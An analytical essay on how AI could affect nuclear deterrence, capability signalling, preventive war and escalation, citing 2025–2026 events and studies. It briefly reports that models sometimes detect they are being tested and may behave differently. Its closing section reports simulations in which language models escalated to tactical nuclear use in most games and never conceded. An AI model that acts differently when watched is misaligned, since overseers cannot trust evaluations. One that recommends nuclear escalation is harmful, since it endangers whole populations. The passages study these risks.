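Lieber and Press argue that the ability to destroy many of an enemy's nuclear weapons could deter it from starting or escalating a conventional war, and could save lives if nuclear war began anyway. They admit this ability might cause arms races and lead other countries to deploy their weapons in dangerous ways. But they think restraint would achieve little, because the United States will keep improving its sensors and precise weapons for conventional war, and the same equipment can threaten nuclear forces.

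Lieber and Press's argument has the most serious consequences for countries with small arsenals. They expect the most powerful countries to keep their weapons safe while weaker ones struggle to do so. They also warn that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, because each weapon a country gives up leaves its enemy one fewer target to destroy. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes, without adopting, the optimists' reply that even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack, because a small probability of retaliation may be enough.

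How much damage a country would accept is a political judgement, as Winter-Levy says, and it will vary with the leader and the stakes. A president might use AI to estimate that an attack would probably leave the rival with two warheads instead of 20, but would still have to decide whether losing two cities was acceptable. If the rival could not predict that decision, it might build more weapons or prepare to launch them sooner.

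## Whether rivals can see and signal what their AI can do

Leaders judge whether their nuclear weapons are safe partly by what they believe a rival's AI can do. They can spy on the rival's projects or listen to what the rival tells them, but neither is very reliable. A country that is ahead may hide its lead to avoid sabotage, and one that is behind may exaggerate its abilities to discourage an attack.

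### What makes a signal believable

Verbal threats are a weak signal, because a bluffer can make them too. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might not believe a Chinese threat to sabotage their AI projects. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to make a threat more believable. Leaders can sink costs, which means paying in advance for something a bluffer would not think worth the money, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by doing something that would hurt them if they later backed down, such as promising voters that the country will fight.

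Suppose a successful bluff would gain a government 10 units. A mobilisation that cost 2 units would prove little, since a successful bluffer would still come out 8 units ahead. One that cost 12 would be convincing, because a bluffer would end up 2 units worse off even if everyone believed the bluff. Leaders who tie their hands lose nothing if the other side gives way, and in Fearon's model they do better on average with this method. But it also creates a greater risk of war, because leaders who are challenged can no longer back down without a serious loss.

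Fearon was writing about intentions, which nobody can observe directly. A government can sometimes prove an ability by demonstrating it, as with a long-range missile test, which a country without such a missile can't fake.

AI might give states a new way to make binding commitments. Delaney suggests that the United States could write rules into its AI models that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rules. He suspects that Washington would be reluctant to restrict itself that much. Chinese leaders would also have to be sure that the rules were in the models the Americans actually used, and that no secret model lacked them.

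### Why showing an advantage may destroy it

It is much easier for a state to show a rival what its missiles can do than what its AI can do. Satellites can count silos, and a missile works just as well after a rival has watched a test flight. But many of the discoveries an AI might make would lose their value once the rival learned of them. If an American AI found a flaw in the software that carries Chinese launch orders, proving this to the Chinese would help their engineers fix it.

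In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that a government has more reason to reveal a secret military capability if it has other ways to achieve the same effect, and if its rival would find the capability hard to counter.

For example, a capability might be worth 100 units in a war that leaders think is 10 percent likely. If a warned rival could cancel nine-tenths of that value, revealing the capability would reduce its expected value by 9 units. If the rival could cancel only a fifth, the reduction would be 2 units. Leaders who expected to gain 5 units by impressing the rival would reveal the capability only in the second case.

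The United States had to choose how much to reveal about its ability to track Soviet submarines. American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines, sometimes for weeks, and the navy kept its methods secret. In the 1980s, however, it publicly described a strategy that included hunting those submarines in a war. Soviet leaders could learn from this that part of their deterrent was in danger, but not how the Americans found it. They already knew some of the details from John Walker, an American navy communications specialist who had been selling them secrets since the late 1960s, and their newer submarines were much quieter.

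Revealing an ability to track a rival's submarines was safer than revealing a software flaw would be, because the rival would need many years to replace a noisy fleet but perhaps only days to patch a program. A government also loses little by revealing a large AI industry, which its rivals can mostly see anyway. But a flaw that could disarm a rival is useful only while it stays secret, so a government that found one would hide it, and the rival would have to guess about the capabilities it most needed to know about.

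In cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, people can sometimes prove an ability without revealing the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about attacks that Anthropic's AI had found, explains that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and check that it recovers secret keys.

A government that wanted to hide its code could instead ask its rival for a challenge, such as a newly encrypted message, and send back the solution. That would prove the ability, but the rival would also learn which encryption to replace. Smaller improvements are harder to prove. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but according to the post, human experts often still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

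### What outsiders can and cannot estimate

Outsiders can estimate the size of a country's AI industry from its data centres and chips. They might conclude, for example, that one country's largest data centre has a tenth of the computing capacity of its rival's.

Such an estimate doesn't reveal how good the AI is. Developers at the smaller site could match those at the larger one if their methods got ten times as much out of the same computing power, and satellites couldn't photograph that improvement. AI Frontiers gives a real example of progress that outsiders missed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its leading American competitors. DeepSeek's developers credited better algorithms, among other things, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

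Released models are easier to study because outsiders can use them. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, or training their own AI on those models' answers, on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (Stan 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). If the agencies were right, those firms have examined the released models very closely. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* reported the same month that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers of AI.

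But the strongest models may be ones that nobody has released, and outsiders know about them mainly from leaks and company announcements. These announcements are noisy signals because they have several audiences. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to impress investors while reassuring governments. A Chinese analyst could reasonably have read "critical" as a warning, a boast or both.

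Even an AI's owners may not know what it can do. Developers learn about many of its abilities by testing it after training. Researchers have found that models sometimes detect signs that they are being tested, which might change how they behave.

Such a suspicion doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything, but it gives developers less reason to assume that the model will act the same way outside a test. An American president could sincerely assure China that no American AI can disable Chinese launch systems, and still be wrong.

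### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, requires governments to notice when a rival has gone too far. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that American spies might miss a powerful new Chinese design for AI models, in which case Washington would do nothing until China had superintelligence. Or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

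It is hard for an intelligence agency to raise fewer false alarms without missing more real breakthroughs, and vice versa. Suppose that in any given year there is a 2 percent chance that the rival is close to a breakthrough. The agency raises the alarm in 80 percent of the years when this is true and in 10 percent of the years when it isn't. About 86 percent of its alarms would then be false. If the agency demanded better evidence, it might cut its false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent but detect only half of the real breakthroughs, and about half of its alarms would still be false.

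Arnold gives several reasons to expect countries to have poor intelligence about their rivals' AI. A breakthrough might happen faster than spies could report it. Spies would have to watch at least a dozen American labs that are developing advanced models. Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to an authoritarian government, though many of them publish their models. A country that feared sabotage would want to seem less advanced than it was, and could use AI to spread false evidence. Finally, it is hard to spy on a rival's progress without also learning how to copy it, so the rival may treat the spying as part of the race.

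Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause more panic. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push governments into accepting inspections, such as checks on where advanced chips are located. Better information would let governments set limits further from the danger point, leaving more time to respond.

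Under MAIM, however, a false alarm could lead a government to sabotage a project run by a nuclear power. Starting with mild measures would limit the damage from a mistake but wouldn't make one less likely. Inspectors could also monitor buildings and chips much more easily than a new algorithm, which a researcher could take away on a memory stick.

Delaney is more optimistic that China would notice American progress, because China is good at spying, American companies are poorly protected, and AI has improved fairly steadily so far. But he adds that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is far harder than tracking its development. Chinese spies could steal a complete copy of an American model and still not know what it would invent.

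### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Outsiders try to learn a great deal from a partial disclosure, as a case from December 2026 shows. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

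The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies disclosed in a joint statement that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. They named no algorithm and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the accompanying guidance told network operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use.

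On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government. They did not reveal their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

Outsiders began drawing conclusions within hours of the first warning. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred which kind of encryption was probably weak by comparing the methods the NSA wanted replaced with the temporary substitutes it accepted. He also inferred that the attack did not need a quantum computer, because nobody had mentioned any progress in building one. He thought the phrase "immediate and widespread" might mean that the attack was possible but too expensive for most organisations.

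A leak also gave outsiders an idea of where to look. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, and had named several areas of mathematics.

Other people read the same warnings differently. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote that academic cryptographers were mostly silent, and that he understood that those who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret.

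*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials had learned of the discovery through classified channels and considered it new and valid. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency prices plunged and an American official assured people they did not need to hoard food.

The news quickly reached China, where Beijing Daily's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) reported the warning on 3 December and noted that the NSA had signed one statement alone and the other jointly. No foreign government seems to have said publicly what it concluded, so one can only infer how a rival would interpret all this.

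A rival could reasonably infer that two American companies have unreleased models able to find important flaws that human experts had missed. Both companies also sank costs, in Fearon's terms, by moving up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. That would be an expensive step to take just to support a bluff.

The rival would find it much harder to infer whether the Americans could now read its messages. That would depend on whether its networks used the same mathematics and on how much an attack cost. By warning everyone, the government gave up some of whatever advantage it had, which suggests that it cared more about protecting its own networks. But new encryption does not protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded, so the NSA might still be able to use the old weakness to read those.

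The rival also could not tell how long the Americans had known. Soghoian says only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. In June, President Trump had issued an order to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. A suspicious analyst in Beijing might take this as a sign that he already knew about the discoveries. Ordinary concern about quantum computers explains the order just as well, but the analyst couldn't rule out the more alarming explanation while the dates were secret.

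The companies' publications are a poor guide to what else they may have found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two earlier discoveries, neither of which affected any system in use. If American companies publish their harmless discoveries and withhold the dangerous ones, a rival will underestimate them if it judges them by what they publish, and may overestimate them if it knows they are withholding some discoveries.

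American analysts have a similar problem with China. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report that credited Chinese models with helping researchers find 63 security weaknesses, 25 of them critical. The report was public, so it shows only what the researchers chose to reveal.

The companies had good reasons to keep the details secret, because criminals could use them before people had replaced their encryption. Nothing in the announcements suggests that anyone can interfere with nuclear launch orders. But a government that already feared an undiscovered flaw in its launch systems would have more reason to worry, and the Americans could not fully reassure it without revealing what they had found.

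### The outages of November 2026

Governments can also misread events that nobody meant as signals. On 11 November 2026, a failure at Microsoft disrupted email around the world. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble on 16 November, and an internal NSA network for classified information went down the next day.

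*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters there was "zero evidence" of hostile action (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

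Officials gave two slightly different explanations for the NSA outage. The NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its mission-critical capabilities were fully operational. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching of flaws that AI had recently helped find in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The explanations are compatible if staff installed the patches during planned maintenance, but a suspicious listener might think one was a cover story.

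The outages happened at a fairly calm time. Trump met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen two days after the NSA's network failed. Even so, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that the failures had set off panic buying. A real cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system was also in the news that month, and it was not clear who was responsible.

During a crisis over Taiwan, the same outages could have looked like the start of a war. American officials might have suspected that China was trying to blind them, and Chinese officials might have wondered whether the Americans were securing their networks before attacking. These reactions are guesses, but a simple calculation shows why the setting matters.

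Suppose the NSA's network fails by accident one week in 100, and an enemy about to attack would disable it half the time. If American leaders put the chance of an attack that week at 1 in 10,000, an outage should raise their estimate only to about 0.5 percent. If a crisis had already led them to put the chance at 5 percent, the same outage should raise it to about 72 percent.

AI may make accidental outages more common, because engineers are rushing to patch the flaws it finds. If accidental outages happened in ten weeks out of 100, an outage during the crisis should raise leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack to only about 21 percent. Leaders would be less likely to panic over an accident, but more likely to dismiss a real attack as another failed update.

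Even 21 percent could be dangerous, because in the earlier example based on Ellsberg's work, leaders who thought retaliation was only 10 percent likely would strike first if they thought the chance that the enemy was about to attack was above 9 percent. Leaders whose own weapons were safe could wait for engineers to find the cause of the outage, but that can take time. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 20 November that the NSA's network seemed to be working again, three days after it had failed.

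## Whether fast progress would tempt a state to attack before it is too late

A preventive attack is deliberate, unlike the unplanned war that a misread outage could start. Leaders launch one because they fear their rival's future strength, and they may understand that rival perfectly well.

### Why promises fail when power is shifting

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why countries fight when war destroys things that both sides value, so that there should usually be a deal both would prefer. One of his answers is that leaders hide or exaggerate their strength, which makes such a deal hard to find. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal may exist but one side will have no reason to keep it later. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) is the standard account of how a shift in power can lead to war even when, as *Demonstrating Restraint*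 puts it, the two sides have complete information.

Suppose two countries are competing for something worth 1 unit a year for 11 years, and one of them will have superintelligence next year. If the other attacks now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole prize. Attacking is therefore worth 5.5 units on average, minus the losses from the war.

If the state waits, its rival can offer it at most this year's whole prize, or 1 unit. After that, the state would win a war only 5 percent of the time, so it can count on only about 0.05 units a year, or 0.5 over the remaining ten years. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.5 units, and war is the better choice if it would do the state less than 4 units of damage.

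Both countries would do better by splitting the prize equally every year than by fighting. The rival might sincerely offer this, but once it had superintelligence, nothing would stop it from taking nearly everything.

Nuclear weapons help to keep the peace in two ways. Because the rival has them, a war would do the weaker country far more than 4 units of damage. The weaker country's own arsenal also limits what the rival can take from it later. If that arsenal let the country keep 0.4 units a year, peace would be worth up to 5 units to it, and it would gain from war only if the damage were less than 0.5 units.

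A country that expects its arsenal to become useless would still avoid an attack that was certain to start a nuclear war, but it might try one that it thought was unlikely to escalate. If nuclear war meant a loss of 100 units and the attack had no other downsides, the country would accept up to a 4 percent risk of nuclear war, compared with only 0.5 percent if its arsenal were secure.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the weaker country's chance of winning a war falls from 50 to 5 percent over ten years instead of one, by 4.5 percentage points a year. If it waits a year, its rival can give it up to 1 unit now, and it still has a 45.5 percent chance of winning the remaining ten. Waiting is therefore worth up to 5.55 units, slightly more than the 5.5 it would expect from fighting now, and the losses from war would be the same in either year. The rival could make a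 large enough concession every year, so the two countries would never have to fight. This is partly why Mazarr's expectation of gradual progress is reassuring.

*Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons why promises are especially weak in the AI case. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial later. A promise to pay $100 billion for breaking its word would deter a country much less if AI had made its economy ten times larger. Second, intentions change. Presidents leave office, and a leader who means to be restrained may feel differently once domination is possible.

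### Winter-Levy's two speeds

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened country adapts its nuclear forces. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens. This could happen because AI improves very quickly, or because a slow bureaucracy fails to respond to ordinary progress.

Some windows would be easier to see coming than others. A country that filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence would have to do it in view of its rivals, who would have time to respond. But if a country used AI to get more out of the satellite images and intercepted signals it already had, its rivals might see no change. They might not know that their missile trucks had become easier to find, so they would have no reason to move them more often.

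Winter-Levy expects institutions to slow the attacker down too, but he cannot say by how much because countries and leaders vary widely. He adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, whereas life after losing an AI race might not be so bad. This gives the weaker country a reason to wait, unless its leaders expect the winner to destroy their state.

If a country faces a period of vulnerability to a leading rival, it may be tempted to strike before that period begins, and the rival may be tempted to strike before it ends.

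### Whether the leader or the follower would attack

Most discussion of preventive war over AI concerns an attack by a country that is behind. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study associated with RAND, and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. But they thought a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

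The earlier example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a country with a monopoly on superintelligence has a 95 percent chance of winning a war this year, but its rival will catch up next year. Attacking now is worth about 10.5 units, minus the country's losses from the war. Waiting is worth at most 6, which is all of this year's prize plus half of the prize for the next ten years. Attacking is therefore better if those losses are below about 4.5, which is close to the weaker country's limit of 4. But the leading country's losses would probably be much smaller, because its AI might help it destroy or block most of the other side's weapons.

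The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument when the United States was the only nuclear power. Several times after 1945, he suggested that the Americans should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He thought a war at that time would be less terrible than a later one between two nuclear powers. People still argue about how far he wanted the threat to go, and he later became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament. The American government never made such a threat, and the war he expected between the two countries never happened.

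American officials considered preventive action more seriously as China approached its first nuclear test. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, had instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

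China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so attacking it would have been far less dangerous for the Americans than attacking a nuclear power. They held back partly because they expected the shift in power to be small. In the example, if the attacker's chance of winning would fall only from 50 to 48 percent, waiting could be worth as much as 5.8, and attacking would be the worse choice even if war did the attacker no harm. The precedent is therefore less reassuring when leaders expect a technology to shift power dramatically.

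Burdette and Demelash also tie the odds of attack to leaders' beliefs about the technology. They found the odds highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. This finding comes from a later version of their paper, quoted in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark.

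In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) argues that advisers who tell governments how powerful AI might become may make a preventive attack more likely. But leaders who haven't been told could find out suddenly from a rival's breakthrough, when they would have the least time to think.

### Power shifts that are hard to see

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in "Known Unknowns" (2014), point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a country's decision to build weapons, not from economic growth. In their model, if rivals can fully see that decision, their threat to attack before the weapons are ready deters the country from starting, and peace holds. War becomes possible when a country might build the weapons secretly, because its rivals may then attack on suspicion.

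The same example shows how strongly a state must suspect a secret project before attacking becomes the better choice. Suppose the state would lose 1 unit by fighting a war. If the rival has no secret project, peace is worth 5.5 to the state and war is worth 4.5. If the rival has one, peace is worth at most 1.5 and war is still worth 4.5. Attacking is better whenever the chance of a secret project is above 25 percent. If better weapons cut the loss from war to 0.4 units, that threshold falls to 10 percent.

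Debs and Monteiro argue that the more easily a country can win a preventive war, the more often it will attack a country it wrongly suspects of arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States had far stronger forces and suspected Iraq of hiding weapons programmes, but it found no active nuclear programme after the invasion.

AI fits this model in one respect, because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. But full visibility might not prevent war, because AI research also produces medicines and commercial software. A government can cancel a bomb project without hurting its economy, but it may continue AI research even if a rival openly threatens to attack. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks more shared knowledge would probably reduce the risk of war, but he warns that a country might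 become more worried as it learned more about a rival's AI.

The Americans also knew what they were looking for in Iraq, whereas a government that worries about superintelligence has to guess whether a project exists, whether it will succeed, and what it might invent. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which an Argentine military engineering school republished, says this uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

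*Demonstrating Restraint* argues, more optimistically, that uncertainty could discourage an attack. A rival may doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that Americans would use it to destroy other countries. If Chinese leaders thought each of these was 50 percent likely, given the ones before it, they would put the chance of all three at 12.5 percent. That is below the example's 25 percent threshold for attacking, so they would wait. Modest American reassurance might then be enough, because it would only have to keep the total below that threshold.

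But the combined probability can rise quickly. If a few breakthroughs and some hostile speeches raised each estimate to 70 percent, the chance of all three would be 34 percent.

### Kreps and Brundage on whether faster is safer

Two chapters in Kreps and colleagues differ on whether fast progress makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far along their rivals are. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

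Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. It could forecast how a blockade or sanctions would affect the other side, and rivals that ran similar simulations might be less likely to misread each other. She therefore argues for moving quickly, provided governments can see roughly what their competitors are doing from evidence such as published test results and computing power use.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, fears that a government might feel forced to rush into a first strike, even with incomplete information, if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The Cold War balance took many years of diplomacy and strategic thinking to develop, but Brundage thinks AI could transform the situation within weeks or months. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer,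 better and more cheaply.

A short transition to superintelligence is safer than a long one only if it does not raise the annual risk of war too much. A 20-year transition with a 2 percent risk of war each year would carry a total risk of about 33 percent. A two-year transition with the same annual risk would carry a total risk of 4 percent. But if haste raised the annual risk to 20 percent, the total over two years would be 36 percent. The two-year transition would be safer as long as its annual risk stayed below about 18 percent.

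Nobody knows these annual risks, and the Cold War offers evidence for both writers' views. The worst crises came in the uncertain early years, as Kreps says, but both superpowers also used those years to put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. If the same changes in weaponry had taken two years, both sides might have faced the crises without a secure arsenal.

Kreps's argument also depends on progress being visible, and a fast race might make it less so. Companies and governments that fear losing have more reason to hide their progress. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. If they also became less open when competitors did, Kreps's safer kind of race would be hard to sustain.

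### RAND's models of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory to examine when countries would choose to go slower. In their model, two countries each choose between careful development and faster development that neglects safety, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either country chooses the faster path, both payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger. A careful country facing a fast one finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

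Both countries will race if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by speeding up while its rival stays careful. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent, so the left side is 2. If c is 1, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but they end up with 5 each instead of the 6 they would each get if both were careful. If c is 3, each prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be, which is the trust dilemma that *The Manhattan Trap* also describes.

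In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then the countries collect smaller benefits from ordinary AI. Suppose c is 1, so that speeding up alone gains a country 1 unit in the round when AGI arrives, and a careful country earns 0.2 units more than a fast one in every other round. Both countries then stay careful only if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 17 percent. When AGI seems close, a country has less to gain from the remaining rounds of cooperation.

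This result suggests that fast progress makes restraint harder, which supports Brundage. But the model assumes that careful companies earn more in the meantime, whereas today's companies usually expect speed to bring in more customers. If speeding up gives a higher payoff in every round, cooperation requires a larger shared danger or, in another version of the game, the threat that speeding up will start a permanent race. The model also gives both countries the same information and payoffs, and neither can attack the other.

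*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models attacks. In its simplest game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but sabotage is the better choice for each country whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the situation less stable.

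Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version, where the dangers of AI accumulate and threaten both countries. These dangers include misuse, AI that its makers cannot control, and the spread of dangerous systems to others. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that a large enough shared danger can make restraint worthwhile.

These models show which assumptions lead to conflict, but they don't test whether those assumptions are true. In a prisoner's dilemma like Root's first game, sabotage is a country's best choice only if it expects the gains to outweigh the harm from any retaliation. If sabotage carried even a small risk of nuclear war, the payoffs could be very different.

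### How fast AI research is moving

Kreps and Brundage made their forecasts in 2025, and progress since then looks closer to Brundage's. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Governments need more than six months to redesign their nuclear forces.

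The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures whether AI or people lead the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, it could go ten times as fast. The trend therefore matters more than the August figure, though six months of data from one company can't show how long it will continue.

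Weapons that need factories or ships will lag behind the research, but software for hacking or analysing satellite images could be ready much sooner. Such software would also be the hardest to detect, so a threatened country might not notice when it first becomes vulnerable.

### Whether officials expect a decisive moment

The risk of a preventive attack depends on what leaders expect, and neither government has publicly planned around a single decisive moment. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, but the race it described was to build the largest AI industry, set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The following month David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the leading models were converging in performance, with none pulling far ahead. Some American officials had taken AGI more seriously earlier. Transformer's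 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about it after ChatGPT's release.

China's main AI plan of August 2025, "AI Plus", focused on using AI throughout the economy. It aimed for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr wrote earlier in 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and that American officials assumed they could stay ahead.

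These beliefs make a preventive war unlikely for now, but they could change quickly. Most of the evidence is older than Anthropic's August estimate and December's cryptographic discoveries. Public plans may also leave out what intelligence agencies tell their leaders.

Stokes's report shows how easily one side could alarm the other. Its summary recommends a rehearsal in which American officials would work out when and how they might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI project. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, Stokes wants the government to plan for extreme measures, including bombing Chinese data centres, but calls such strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military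 Strikes*, mentions the strikes but not that warning.

The proposal reached Chinese readers within days. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the news site Guancha (观察者网), called it reckless in the extreme and accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. Guancha does not speak for the Chinese government, and Stokes left the American government years ago. But if Chinese leaders took such proposals for official plans, they would have good reason to disperse and hide their AI projects. American analysts would then see less of China's progress and, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, might be more willing to recommend an attack on suspicion alone.

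## How AI advice and automatic retaliation could change escalation

Deterrence theory assumes that people read a rival's signals and then decide what to do. AI could weaken that assumption. Leaders might rely on AI advice that is too far beyond their own knowledge for them to check, or they might set up machines that retaliate without an order.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have to study AI advice in nuclear crises through simulations. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) in simulated conflicts between invented countries. Most of the models escalated the conflicts, in rare cases to nuclear use. Payne ran much longer games with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

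Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

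Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95 percent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these deadline games, it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes. The rules included random accidents that could make a nuclear action more extreme, and one of them turned those strikes into a full-scale war. Another accident caused GPT-5.2's other full-scale war, and Gemini was the only model that chose one deliberately.

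The rules encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Some scenarios encouraged it more strongly, including one in which the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. All three full-scale wars occurred in that scenario or in one where losing meant the end of the regime.

The 95 percent figure may also be too high. Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike, so the figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be sure of every finding, and the developers have since released newer models.

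### Two later experiments

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use than Payne did, but they asked single questions instead of running a game. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked each model to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The questions had no score to win and no opponent who kept escalating, which may explain much of the difference.

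The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

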